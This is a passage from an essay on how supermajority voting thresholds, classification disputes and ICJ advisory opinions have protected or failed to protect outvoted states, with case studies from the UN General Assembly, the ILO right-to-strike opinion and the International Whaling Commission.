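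The United Nations' *Political and security questions*, a chapter of its yearbook, sets out the legal arguments. Australia, Japan and others pointed to the word "expel" in the Albanian draft, since Article 18 lists expulsion as an important question. Opponents of the American drafts, including France, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, argued that the issue was one of credentials, since China was already a member and the Assembly only had to decide which government represented it. Algeria added that a separate seat for Taiwan would amount to admitting a new member, so on that argument it was the American plan that needed a two-thirds majority.

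The Assembly then held a series of votes:

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the voting | 53 | 56 | 19 | Rejected |
| Vote on the two-thirds requirement first | 61 | 53 | 15 | Adopted |
| Require two-thirds to deprive Taipei of representation | 55 | 59 | 15 | Rejected |
| Vote separately on the expulsion clause | 51 | 61 | 16 | Rejected |
| Seat Beijing and expel Taipei's representatives (resolution 2758) | 76 | 35 | 17 | Adopted |

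The loudest celebration came after the General Assembly rejected the two-thirds requirement. The China Project's *When the PRC won the 'China' seat at the UN* (2020) recounts that even American allies had come to see the requirement as a gimmick for thwarting the majority. Taipei's delegation called the rejection a flagrant violation of the Charter and left before the final vote.

Resolution 2758 received 76 of the 111 votes cast, or 68.5%. Two-thirds of 111 is 74, so if every state had voted the same way, the resolution would have passed under a two-thirds rule with two votes to spare.

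But some states probably would have voted differently under a two-thirds requirement. Tunisia had submitted three drafts, expecting the Assembly to require a two-thirds majority. When the motion to require one failed, Tunisia withdrew them and announced that it would vote for the Albanian text. UPI's news report *Red China gains U.N. position* (1971) described "a stampede" to Beijing's side. At least 17 of the 76 states that voted for resolution 2758 had not voted against the two-thirds requirement. If three of the 76 had voted no instead, the resolution would have fallen short of two-thirds.

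Some of those 17 may have backed the American motion as a favour to Washington while already meaning to vote for Beijing. So although the classification vote removed the obstacle, nobody can show that it decided the result. It did affect which proposals the Assembly considered, because the two-seat draft never came to a vote. Even if the Albanian draft had failed, Taipei would probably have gained only a short delay, since Beijing had said it would have nothing to do with the UN if Taipei kept a seat.

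### When a majority disregards the list

Some later votes on the Middle East are harder to explain than the dispute over Taipei's seat, where Taipei's supporters may have been wrong that replacing a delegation is an expulsion. The United Nations record of practice under Article 18 for 1979 to 1984 describes two American attempts to apply the two-thirds rule to drafts that dealt with peace and security. In 1979 the Assembly rejected the first attempt by 65 votes to 53. The draft, which condemned agreements between two states on war and peace, then passed by 75 votes to 33, which was above two-thirds anyway.

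In 1984 one of the drafts called for a peace conference and another described Israel's actions as a continuing threat to international peace and security. The American delegate argued that Article 18(2) left the Assembly "no choice" but to require a two-thirds majority. Democratic Yemen asked the UN's Legal Counsel for an opinion, and he concluded that the first draft did require two-thirds. He added that the Assembly's practice had varied and that its decisions on such points did not bind later sessions. The Assembly rejected the American motion by 69 votes to 28, with 23 abstentions, and adopted both drafts.

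At the same session, Iran moved that all resolutions and amendments on apartheid require a two-thirds majority. The United States opposed the motion, but it passed by 81 votes to 33. Requiring two-thirds for amendments helps those who favor the existing draft, because it can block changes that a smaller majority would support. This had happened in the Assembly's debate on Namibia, where a standing rule classified the relevant questions as important. Proposed amendments fell short of two-thirds, and the original texts then passed easily.

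The clearest case of classification deciding an outcome came in December 2018, when the United States proposed a resolution condemning Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza. The Jordan Times reported that Kuwait requested a two-thirds requirement. The Assembly agreed by 75 votes to 72, according to *UN General Assembly failed to condemn Hamas, but adopts additional anti-Israel resolution* (2018), published by the advocacy group UN Watch. The draft then received 87 votes to 58, with 32 abstentions, according to UN News' *US resolution to condemn activities of Hamas voted down in General Assembly* (2018). That was a simple majority, but two-thirds required 97 votes. If two states had changed sides on Kuwait's motion, the draft would have passed.

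The draft dealt with rocket fire into civilian areas, so the Assembly could reasonably treat it as a recommendation on peace and security. The United States had made the same kind of argument about Middle East drafts in 1979 and 1984. The Assembly's record makes it hard to believe that the text of Article 18 determined the 2018 classification, though none of this proves that the classification was wrong.

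### Fixing the majority in advance

In 1998 the General Assembly was debating whether to enlarge the Security Council, and Germany and Japan hoped for permanent seats. A group of states tried to settle the required majority before the Assembly had a specific proposal to vote on. Under Article 108, a Charter amendment needed two-thirds of all members, then 124 of 185. But supporters of enlargement might first have sought a resolution settling the plan in outline, which under Article 18 would have needed only two-thirds of those voting. If 50 members had abstained or stayed away, 90 votes would have been enough, less than half the membership.

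Egypt, Italy, Mexico, Pakistan and 23 other states proposed that any resolution "with Charter amendment implications" should need the Article 108 majority. Pakistan's delegate said this protected small and medium-sized states. Italy's delegate called it a "constitutional absurdity" that the Assembly might create permanent seats and choose their holders with fewer than 124 votes.

The British delegate replied that Article 108 applied only to amendments themselves, and that Article 18 governed everything before that stage. The United Nations' *United Kingdom Tells General Assembly Procedure Is Unacceptable* (1998) reports that Japan took the same view. Brazil's delegate went further in the opening debate, arguing that applying the higher majority to other resolutions would itself amend the Charter, and that states could later use the precedent to obstruct other causes (United Nations, 1998).

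Lithuania's delegate thought the worry was misplaced because any amendment would still need ratification by 124 states, including the five permanent members. In his view, this ruled out "someone sneaking into permanent seats through backdoors, windows, chimneys or any other loopholes". He was right that ratification would still be required, but an early vote could have put pressure on the states that had to ratify, as the Assembly's 1963 vote to enlarge the Council did.

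Both camps withdrew their texts, and on 23 November 1998 the Assembly adopted a compromise from its President, Didier Opertti, without a vote. The compromise became resolution 53/30, the UN General Assembly's *Question of equitable representation on and increase in the membership* (1998). In its single sentence, the Assembly "determines not to adopt any resolution or decision" on Council membership "and related matters" without the votes of at least two-thirds of all members, currently 129 of 193.

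### What resolution 53/30 settled

The resolution settled how many votes were required, but states had disagreed more about why. Twenty states, including France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, had proposed amendments to Egypt's draft. Like the draft, the amendments referred to two-thirds of all members, but they used it to define the "general agreement" that the Assembly had been seeking since 1993. Pakistan suspected that replacing the voting threshold with a definition was a way to lower the threshold.

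The legal basis for the two-thirds rule remained open. Resolution 53/30 mentions the Charter's chapter on amendments but not Article 108. The United Nations' *Closing Two and Half Days of Debate on Council Reform* (1998) records that the American delegate welcomed wording that did not "compromise or challenge the Charter", and repeated that only an actual amendment required the higher majority. Shortly before, Italy's delegate had said that adopting the text would solemnly reaffirm a principle. One side could therefore treat the threshold as existing law, and the other as a promise about how the Assembly would behave.

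The difference would matter if a later majority wanted to set aside the resolution. The reasoning of the 1977 memorandum implies that the Assembly cannot require two-thirds of all members for a decision under Article 18, which specifies two-thirds of those voting. Defenders can answer that the Assembly may decline to adopt something, and that it did so here without objection. But if the resolution is only a promise, a later session could perhaps withdraw it by simple majority. Its supporters would reply that withdrawal is a "related matter" and needs two-thirds of all members. The text does not resolve this dispute.

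### Is a two-thirds rule only as strong as a simple majority?

The two-thirds rule has sometimes been only as strong as the majority that decides when it applies. This was nearly true for Taipei, which gained the rule's protection through a simple majority and lost it when that majority ended. It was also true of the Middle East drafts in 1984, even though the Charter lists peace and security among the questions that require a two-thirds vote.

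Elections are the best counterexample. In October 1979 Colombia and Cuba were competing for the last vacant seat on the Security Council. With only two candidates, a simple majority would have settled the election on the next ballot, barring a tie. The Assembly instead kept to the two-thirds rule and voted until both withdrew, electing Mexico on the 155th ballot in January 1980. The rule seems to have held because the Charter describes this category so precisely that nobody could plausibly claim an election to the Security Council was something else, although every state also has an interest in keeping election rules stable. Vaguer terms are open to the trouble seen with "peace and security". That would include the "major decisions" that need a special majority in one proposal for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence.

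Another reply is that disputes over classification seldom change the outcome. Of the 2,025 resolutions the Assembly adopted between 1979 and 1984, the United Nations counted only four that passed with less than a two-thirds majority. The Assembly adopted 1,157 of the 2,025 without a vote. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a two-thirds rule doesn't help a minority smaller than one-third, however the Assembly classifies the question.

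Agreeing on a classification in advance probably helps more. The rule on Namibia, then called South West Africa, dated from 1954. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (1955) whether the rule correctly interpreted an earlier opinion, and the Court said it did. The Assembly was still applying the rule thirty years later. A state that wants to evade such a rule has to attack a general commitment openly, which is harder than winning a procedural vote on one draft.

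A treaty could also require a two-thirds vote to decide that a proposal is not important. This would stop a simple majority from avoiding the threshold by reclassifying a proposal, but it would let any group of more than one-third call a routine matter important and block it.

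## Three disputes sent to the International Court of Justice

An international organisation can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what a treaty requires. No outside body reviewed the General Assembly's votes on China's seat or on Hamas, but in 1949 the Assembly did ask the Court whether it could admit new members without the Security Council. Ten years later a new maritime organisation asked whether it had filled one of its committees lawfully. The most recent of these requests came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose members had argued for decades over whether a convention that never mentions strikes protects the right to strike.

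### Admission without the Security Council

Under Article 4(2) of the UN Charter, the General Assembly admits new members "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". By 1949 the Cold War had left about a dozen applicants waiting. The Soviet Union vetoed applications from states such as Ireland, Italy and Portugal, while Western members withheld their votes from Soviet allies such as Albania, Bulgaria and Romania.

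Argentina argued that the Council only gave advice, so the Assembly could admit a state even if the Council's vote had failed. This reading would have ended the veto over membership without changing the voting rule in Article 27. The Assembly did not adopt it. In November 1949, it asked the Court whether the Assembly could admit a state when the Council had made no recommendation, either because the candidate had too few votes or because a permanent member had voted against it.

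In *Competence of the General Assembly for the Admission of a State* (1950), the International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to two, that the General Assembly cannot admit a state without the Security Council's recommendation. It reasoned that the word "upon" in the Charter makes the recommendation the foundation of the Assembly's decision, so it has to come first. Some governments had invited the judges to study the Charter's drafting records, but the judges declined because they thought the words were clear. They added that the Charter does not place the Council below the Assembly, and that the Assembly has no power to reverse the meaning of a Council vote.

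The wording of the request helped the permanent members. The Court pointed out that nobody had asked it whether a veto could defeat a recommendation that had enough votes to pass. The judges answered on the assumption, built into the question, that no recommendation existed in such a case.

The Assembly complied. Most of the applicants waited until December 1955, when the two blocs made a deal and the Council recommended sixteen states together. The rule still holds. In April 2024 the United States vetoed full membership for Palestine, and the following month the Assembly voted 143 to 9 to give Palestine extra rights, though not a vote, and asked the Council to reconsider. The Court's opinion is probably not the only reason the rule has lasted, since the permanent members would have resisted losing the veto over membership whatever the judges had said.

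### The largest ship-owning nations

The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now called the International Maritime Organization, held its first Assembly in London in January 1959. The Assembly had to elect a Maritime Safety Committee of fourteen members. Article 28(a) of the constituent treaty required that "not less than eight" of them be "the largest ship-owning nations". The clause protected states with large fleets from being outvoted by a majority of states with small ones.

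Liberia then had the third-largest registered fleet in the world and Panama the eighth-largest. The Assembly passed over both and elected France and West Germany, which ranked ninth and tenth. Several traditional maritime powers defended the result, arguing that most ships under the Liberian and Panamanian flags belonged to foreigners, many of them American or Greek, so neither country was really a ship-owning nation. They also argued that the word "elected" left the Assembly free to judge which states qualified.

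Within days the Assembly agreed to ask the Court whether it had constituted the committee in accordance with the treaty. On 8 June 1960 the Court replied, by nine votes to five, that it had not. The judges read "shall be" as requiring the Assembly to seat the eight largest ship-owning nations, and held that calling the process an election did not give it a free choice. They measured size by registered tonnage. The treaty used tonnage in its clause on entry into force, and the organisation used it to share out costs among its members. Tonnage was also much easier to apply than investigating who really owned each ship.

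In April 1961 the Assembly dissolved the committee, elected a new one that included Liberia and Panama, and confirmed what the old committee had done. The member states then formally amended the rule. From 1968 the Assembly chose eight committee members from among the ten largest ship-owning nations, so it could again leave out two of them, now lawfully. A further amendment opened the committee to every member state in 1978.

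Of the three cases, this one offers the most hope that a court will protect an outvoted minority. The Assembly had already acted against Liberia and Panama, and it reversed itself after a non-binding opinion from the Court. But the two states also had the United States arguing on their side, and a safety committee without states that had such large fleets would have been less useful to everyone.

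### A right that the convention does not mention

The ILO, founded in 1919, has 187 member states, whose governments share its decisions with representatives of employers and workers. It drafts labour conventions, which bind only the states that ratify them. Convention 87, adopted in 1948, protects freedom of association and has 158 ratifications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026). Article 3 gives organisations of workers and employers the right "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes". The convention is not a constituent treaty, but the dispute over it concerned the principle that a state takes on only the obligations it has ratified, a protection every ILO member relies on.

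A Committee of Experts, twenty independent specialists chosen by the ILO's Governing Body, checks how states apply ILO conventions. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) recounts how the committee gradually came to its view on strikes. In 1959 the committee saw only a "possibility" that a ban on strikes might conflict with Convention 87. By 1983 it considered a general ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association, and in 1992 it concluded that the right to organise activities in Article 3 includes strikes. *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023), by the ILO's secretariat, gives a simpler account, in which the experts have held this view for over 70 years.

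Other ILO bodies also came to treat the right to strike as protected by Convention 87. In 1952 the Committee on Freedom of Association, which hears complaints, called the right an essential part of trade union rights, but it did not link the right to the convention until 1977. Five commissions of inquiry, from one on Greece in 1971 to one on Myanmar in 2023, found that the convention protected it.

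Employers' representatives began to object in 1989. They argued that nothing in the wording or the drafting history gave workers a right to strike, so the experts were adding an obligation that no state had ratified. They also denied that the experts had authority to interpret conventions. They could point to Article 37(1) of the ILO Constitution, under which any question or dispute about the interpretation of a convention "shall be referred for decision to the International Court of Justice". In 2013 they argued that the ILO would have to amend its Constitution before the experts could have this power.

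### From the 2012 breakdown to the Court

Each June a committee of governments, employers and workers picks the most serious cases from the experts' report and questions the states concerned. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases about the right to strike. The two sides could not agree on a list, so for the first time the committee examined no cases. It later resumed work, but since 2012 it has left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention 87. Because the committee worked by agreement, the employers could stop it from enforcing a reading they rejected, even though they had no formal veto.

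The Governing Body tried to settle the dispute internally, without success. In 2014 it accepted a statement that the experts must determine the legal meaning of conventions but that their opinions are not binding, so each side could cite part of it. In 2015 the governments' group recognised that the right to strike is linked to freedom of association.

In July 2023 the workers' group asked the Governing Body to refer the dispute to the Court, and 36 governments eventually supported the request. The employers objected that the workers had bypassed the usual procedure for setting the agenda. But any sixteen of the Governing Body's 56 members can compel a special meeting, as can twelve of the fourteen workers' representatives. All fourteen signed a request for one. The employers then asked for another meeting to begin work on a protocol defining the scope and limits of the right to strike. A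 protocol was consistent with their main argument, because each state could have decided for itself whether to ratify it.

On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body voted by 33 to 21, with 2 abstentions, to refer the dispute to the Court (ILO, *The Request for an Advisory Opinion*, 2023). The employers hold fourteen votes, so presumably at least seven governments also opposed the referral. The next day the Governing Body declined to put the protocol on the agenda for 2024.

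The workers had also wanted to ask whether the Committee of Experts was competent to derive a right to strike from the convention and to specify its limits. That question was removed from the resolution before the vote. Some participants later asked the Court to consider the wider dispute, but it refused to reintroduce a question the Governing Body had deliberately left out.

Eighteen states and five organisations spoke at the hearings of 6 to 8 October 2025. Harold Koh, for the International Trade Union Confederation, warned that if the Court ruled against the right to strike, employers would challenge it country by country, starting where courts were compliant and civil society weak. Roberto Suárez Santos, for the employers, replied that national rules on strikes differ too much for the Court to impose an abstract right on everyone. His colleague Rita Yip called the unions' warnings "inflammatory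 and alarmist", as The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike* reported. Most participants supported the right. Four participating states, Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland, opposed the unions' reading.

### The opinion of May 2026

The Court gave its opinion on 21 May 2026 and held by ten votes to four that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. It began with the ordinary meaning of the text, reasoning that "activities" is a broad word, that a strike is something workers' organisations do to defend their members' interests, and that silence on a subject does not by itself exclude it. The convention expressly lets national law limit its guarantees for the police and the armed forces, but has no similar exception for strikes.

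The Court then asked whether the parties' practice established their agreement, the test in Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention. It found that a significant majority of the parties had accepted the experts' reading but that some had clearly opposed it. This opposition was enough to rule out agreement, so the objecting states won on this point. The Court also held that statements by the ILO's supervisory bodies are not in themselves practice of the parties.

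They lost on the next step, under Article 31(3)(c), which requires an interpreter to consider other rules of international law that apply between the parties. The Court turned to the two UN human rights covenants of 1966, one of which expressly protects the right to strike. Only eight parties to Convention 87 have not joined that covenant, and only four have joined neither. The Court examined how those four, Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia, had responded to the ILO, and found no sign that they rejected the right. It noted that Costa Rica and Switzerland, which opposed the right in the proceedings, had joined the covenant without a reservation on strikes. It concluded that the covenants helped show a "common understanding" among the parties to Convention 87.

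The Court's two steps are hard to reconcile. The Court could not find an agreement in the parties' practice because of open opposition, yet it found a common understanding among the same states by looking at a different treaty. A government can accept a right to strike in the covenant, where the right is subject to national law, and still deny that Convention 87 contains one. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, accepts the outcome but questions the reasoning on grounds of state consent.

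The drafting history was the employers' best evidence. In 1948 the ILO's secretariat wrote that several governments had stressed, "justifiably it would appear", that the proposed convention covered freedom of association and not the right to strike. The Court called the history inconclusive because the secretariat had asked in its questionnaire only about strikes by public officials, and most governments had answered only that question. This is a fair point about the governments' replies, but a less convincing answer to the secretariat's own, more general conclusion.

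The Court used the remaining material only to confirm its reading. It said it could give "great weight" to the ILO's supervisory bodies, although it was not obliged to follow them. It also used the practice of most parties, which had failed the test of Article 31(3)(b), as a supplementary aid under Article 32. Judge Nolte, whose work for the International Law Commission had helped define the difference between these two uses of practice, voted with the majority of judges.

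Judge Tomka thought the convention protects the formation, autonomy and internal administration of organisations, but not particular forms of economic action. Judge Xue called the ruling "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*. Judges Abraham and Hmoud also voted against it.

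### What the opinion left open

Unions celebrated the opinion, which the Canadian Labour Congress' *Canada's unions helped secure a historic ICJ ruling* (2026) called "a victory for workers everywhere". Paul van der Heijden, a labour law expert, told the Associated Press that it would help workers whose strikes are challenged in court. Lawyers writing for employers in Mondaq's *International Court Of Justice Recognizes The Right To Strike* instead stressed that the Court expressly did not determine the content or scope of the right to strike, or the conditions for using it.

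The argument may now move to the limits of the right to strike. A state can accept that Convention 87 protects strikes and still disagree with the experts about whether nurses or air traffic controllers may stop work. The Governing Body dropped its question about the experts' competence, so nobody has settled who decides such points. Third World Network reports that the Governing Body is due to discuss its response in November 2026.

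It is also unclear how far the opinion binds the ILO. Advisory opinions are generally not binding, but under Article 37(1) disputes go to the Court "for decision", and the Governing Body repeated those words in its resolution. Workers can therefore argue that the organisation must treat the opinion as final, even though no judgment obliges any state to change its law.

### What made review possible

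| | UN admission | IMCO committee | Right to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed words | "upon the recommendation" | "largest ship-owning nations" | "activities" |
| Who asked | General Assembly | IMCO Assembly | ILO Governing Body |
| Time from request to opinion | Just over 3 months | Nearly 17 months | About 30 months |
| Vote of the judges | 12–2 | 9–5 | 10–4 |
| Reading that prevailed | The Council must recommend first | The eight largest fleets have seats | The convention protects strikes |

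Under the UN Charter, only the General Assembly, the Security Council, and other UN organs and specialised agencies authorised by the General Assembly can request an advisory opinion. A minority of states therefore needs a majority in one of these bodies to send its case to the Court. Liberia and Panama obtained one in their organisation's assembly, which had just voted against them. If two states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction over their disputes, one can sue the other without any organisation's permission, as Australia did when it sued Japan over whaling.

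Even a clause that seems to make referral compulsory may not lead to it automatically. Article 37(1) of the ILO Constitution uses the word "shall", but the dispute over strikes ran for 34 years before anyone invoked it. The employers had cited the Court's authority to deny the experts' authority, then voted against going to the Court. A treaty that let, say, a quarter of the members refer a dispute would protect a minority much better, although a determined group could use that power to delay decisions it disliked.

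Whoever drafts the question partly determines the Court's answer. In its 1949 question, the General Assembly took the effect of the veto for granted, and the ILO left the experts' powers out of its question. The Court kept to the terms of both requests.

Delay does less harm when a treaty keeps the existing rule in force until the Court has answered. The states applying for UN membership in 1949 stayed outside the organization. But the IMCO committee worked without Liberia and Panama for more than two years, and the Assembly then approved the committee's measures. A correct opinion seventeen months later might be useless if the safeguard was meant to stop an irreversible decision.

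None of the three opinions could force an organisation to act. The UN and IMCO complied because their members were willing to, but France and the Soviet Union were unwilling to comply after Certain Expenses.

Precise wording probably helped the states that relied on the text in 1950 and 1960. "Upon the recommendation" is hard to read as "without a recommendation", and the judges could rank fleets from a shipping register once they had chosen a measure. The word "activities" gave the employers less definite support. But judges can still disagree about precise wording, as the vote on the shipping clause was closer than the vote on strikes.

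Three cases do not show that courts generally protect minorities. The Court upheld a veto in 1950, restored two outvoted states to a committee in 1960 and rejected a minority's reading in 2026. It also sided with the organisation in Certain Expenses and Namibia. The sample is also skewed, because the Court sees only the disputes that a majority is willing to send it. A majority that expects to lose, or sees no need for a ruling, can settle the matter by its own vote, as the General Assembly did with the two-thirds rule.

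## The Whaling Commission's three-quarters rule

Australia sued Japan in 2010, late in a dispute over whaling that began in the 1970s. Both states belonged to the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, which whaling countries had made to avoid running out of whales. By 2010, about half the members wanted no commercial whaling at all. The convention protects outvoted states with a three-quarters voting rule and a right to opt out, and the wording of both is the same as in 1946.

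### Binding rules and recommendations

The limits on catching whales are in an annex called the Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can amend. Each member state has one vote. Article III of the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946) requires a simple majority of the members voting for most decisions, but three-quarters for an amendment to the Schedule. Abstentions don't count, so slightly more than a quarter of the votes cast can block an amendment.

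A state that loses the vote can still refuse the new rule by objecting within ninety days after the Commission notifies it of the amendment. If one state objects, the others get at least ninety more days to decide whether to object too. The amendment then binds every state except the objectors, which stay exempt until they withdraw their objections. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention* (1951) shows that Australia used this right in 1951 against a rule on sperm whales.

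Article VI lets the Commission make recommendations on anything to do with whaling, which it does through non-binding resolutions that need only a simple majority. Article VIII lets any government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit", and exempts that whaling from the rest of the convention.

The rule on joining mattered as much as the voting rules. Any government can join without the existing members' approval by sending written notice to the United States, which keeps the treaty.

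### How the moratorium reached three-quarters

In 1973 the United States asked the Commission to halt commercial whaling for ten years. Eight members voted in favour, five voted against and one abstained. The whaling states blocked the proposal because it won only 62% of the votes cast, short of the required three-quarters.

On 23 July 1982 the Commission adopted an indefinite moratorium by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. The proposal needed three-quarters of the 32 votes cast, or 24. Opponents had two more votes than in 1973, but their share had fallen from 38% to 22%. The proposal would have failed if two supporters had voted no.

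The Commission had grown from 14 members to almost 40, and most of the new members had no whaling industry. Whaling states have long complained that environmental groups recruited some of these new members and paid their dues. Even if this is true, the convention does not forbid it. Some older members had also given up whaling and changed sides. The whaling states lost their protection without anyone reinterpreting the words "three-fourths majority", because a threshold set as a share of the votes depends on who is voting.

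The moratorium set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It looked temporary, since the same paragraph provided for a scientific assessment by 1990 and a review of the limits. But changing the limits takes another three-quarters vote, so just over a quarter of the members voting can keep the ban in place, whereas a minority of that size could once block it.

The right to opt out worked as written, at least at first. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in time, so the moratorium did not bind them. Norway has kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan withdrew its objection in 1986. According to the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Australia said that Japan did so under pressure from other countries, particularly because it faced American trade sanctions. The treaty let Japan opt out but did not protect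 it from economic pressure for doing so.

Small Caribbean, African and Pacific states later joined the Commission or changed their position, and many voted with Japan. In 2006, at a meeting in St Kitts and Nevis, this group won a resolution by 33 votes to 32 declaring that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The moratorium stayed in force because amending the Schedule requires a three-quarters majority.

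Critics accuse Japan of buying these votes with aid. *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda*, a press release from the campaign group OceanCare, reports that Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner, Daven Joseph, was asked in 2024 about a possible deal. Joseph pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and asked, "Is that wrong?" His answer confirms the aid but doesn't prove that it determined his country's vote.

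### Iceland leaves and comes back

Iceland voted against the moratorium in 1982 but did not file an objection, so the ban applied to it. It left the Commission in 1992. In 2001 it tried to rejoin with a reservation stating that it did not accept the paragraph containing the moratorium. This would have given Iceland the exemption it had failed to claim in time.

The convention has no rule on reservations, so the members had to decide who could judge Iceland's. In 2001 a narrow majority held that the Commission could, and refused the reservation. Many of the other members would not take part in that vote because they thought the Commission had no such power. Iceland tried again in October 2002 with a promise not to resume commercial whaling before 2006, and the Commission accepted it as a member by 19 votes to 18. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

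Several states protested that the reservation was invalid. Their argument had merit, because a state that can leave and return with a reservation effectively has no deadline for objecting to a rule. The Commission decided by a simple majority, with a margin of one vote, that a whaling state was not bound by a rule that had needed a three-quarters majority to pass.

### Resolutions against scientific whaling

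Once the moratorium bound Japan, its government relied on Article VIII. Japan's first Antarctic research programme, JARPA, began in the 1987–88 season and killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. JARPA II followed in 2005 without a break. Japan sold the meat, which Article VIII allows.

Opponents did not have the votes to bind Japan, and a Schedule amendment cannot change Article VIII because the article is in the convention itself. Instead, they used resolutions to say what the article should mean. In 1986 the Commission recommended by consensus that governments consider whether non-lethal methods could meet their research aims. A much stricter 1995 resolution, which passed without consensus, recommended that researchers kill whales only in "exceptional circumstances", for critically important questions that they could not answer in any other way.

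Australia argued in its lawsuit that these texts amounted to a subsequent agreement or subsequent practice of the parties under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, and that Article VIII therefore allowed lethal research only when no other method was available. Japan answered that recommendations are not binding and that it had not supported many of the resolutions, but it accepted a duty to give them due consideration.

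### What the Court decided

The International Court of Justice rejected Australia's argument about the resolutions. Many of them had passed without the support of all the parties, and "in particular, without the concurrence of Japan", so they could not show the parties' agreement. The resolutions adopted by consensus did not help Australia much either, because they only asked governments to consider non-lethal methods.

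The Court said that resolutions adopted by consensus or by unanimous vote may still affect interpretation. This gives a minority a reason to call for a vote even when it will lose. A state that joins a consensus on a mild text out of politeness may find that text cited against it later.

The resolutions still had some legal effect on Japan. The Court held that parties have a duty to co-operate with the Commission and its Scientific Committee, and so "should give due regard" to recommendations to assess non-lethal alternatives. Japan had to show that it had considered them, though it could reject them. When a judge asked what analysis it had done, Japan pointed to a one-page 1997 summary of disagreements among scientists and an unpublished 2007 paper about the earlier programme. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales.

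The Court did not say whether the duty of due regard covers resolutions that a state voted against. The recommendations it applied to Japan had passed by consensus, and Japan had accepted the duty, so the question did not arise. If the duty also covers contested resolutions, a simple majority can require every member to explain its conduct, but not to follow the resolution.

Japan lost mainly because of how it had designed its whaling programme, JARPA II. The judges accepted that the programme could broadly count as scientific research, but they read "for purposes of" as a separate test. They asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and held that a government's opinion of its own permits could not settle this.

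The sample sizes were hard to defend. Under JARPA, Japan had aimed to kill about 400 minke whales a year, while under JARPA II it aimed for about 850, along with 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan said the new programme had more ambitious aims, but the Court found that the two programmes overlapped considerably. Japan had also started JARPA II before the Scientific Committee finished reviewing JARPA. It gave little explanation for its sample sizes, killed far fewer whales than planned and set no end date. The 2007 paper called lethal methods "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research.

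The International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII. The moratorium therefore applied to the hunt, and Japan had broken it. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under that programme. The decision did not affect Japan's hunt in the northern Pacific or rule out future whaling that complied with the convention (Payne, *Australia v. Japan*, 2014).

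The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2014-5* (2014) cites the Court's passages on due regard and non-lethal methods as a basis for stricter review of research permits, and asks governments to issue none until that review is complete. It passed by 35 votes to 20, so under the Court's reasoning it could not count as an agreement on the meaning of Article VIII. Japan began a smaller Antarctic programme in 2015. That October it changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea, so other states could no longer sue it over whaling on the jurisdictional basis Australia had used.

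### Florianópolis and Japan's departure

At its meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, on 13 September 2018, the Commission adopted the Florianópolis Declaration by 40 votes to 27, with 4 abstentions. The declaration reaffirmed the moratorium, called lethal research unnecessary and described the Commission's role as restoring whale populations to their levels before industrial whaling. It received 60% of the votes cast, which is enough for a resolution but well short of the three-quarters needed to amend the Schedule.

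The next day the Commission rejected a Japanese plan by 41 votes to 27. According to Gazeta's *Proposta que abria espaço pra liberação da caça de baleias é barrada*, a Brazilian news report, the plan would have created a committee on sustainable whaling and lowered the three-quarters requirement to a simple majority. A Brazilian official said the second change might have let Japan gather enough countries to end the moratorium at a later meeting.

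Japan was thus trying to remove a rule that had been meant to protect states like itself. The moratorium was already in place, and Japan's opponents could use the threshold to keep it there. Even if Japan had won the vote, a new voting rule would not have bound any state that refused it. The three-quarters rule is in Article III, and the convention has no procedure for amending its own articles, so the general law of treaties would have applied.

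Japan announced its withdrawal on 26 December 2018. Article XI allows a state to leave on 30 June if it gives notice by 1 January, so Japan's withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. It resumed commercial whaling the next day. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic and now hunts in its own waters. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) reports that Japan authorised the killing of up to 412 whales in 2026.

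Japan got most of what it wanted by leaving the Commission, and its whaling in the Southern Ocean ended, as the majority had wanted. But the Commission can no longer set limits for Japan, one of the three countries that still hunt whales commercially. The outcome might have been very different if Japan had needed something that only the Commission could provide.

### The deadlock since 2019

Supporters of whaling can still use the three-quarters rule to block new restrictions. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the late 1990s. The International Whaling Commission's *CO2415 Schedule Amendment 2024 by Agreed by vote* (2024) records 40 votes in favour and 14 against, with 3 abstentions. The proposal needed 41 votes, though 40 would have been enough if one opponent had abstained.

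With margins this thin, absences and unpaid dues can decide the result. The French campaign group Robin des Bois complains in *Lima, the review* that Estonia and Slovenia missed the 2024 meeting and that Romania had not paid its dues. Benin voted against the sanctuary, although its president had told Brazil's president that he supported it.

At the Commission's latest meeting, in Hobart in September and October 2026, the sanctuary proposal fell four votes short. taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* reports that Finland and Luxembourg, which support the sanctuary, were absent. It also reports that environmental groups believe Japan has built an alliance of African and Caribbean states to represent its interests in the Commission. If they are right, a state can leave an organisation and still keep some of its power to block decisions there.

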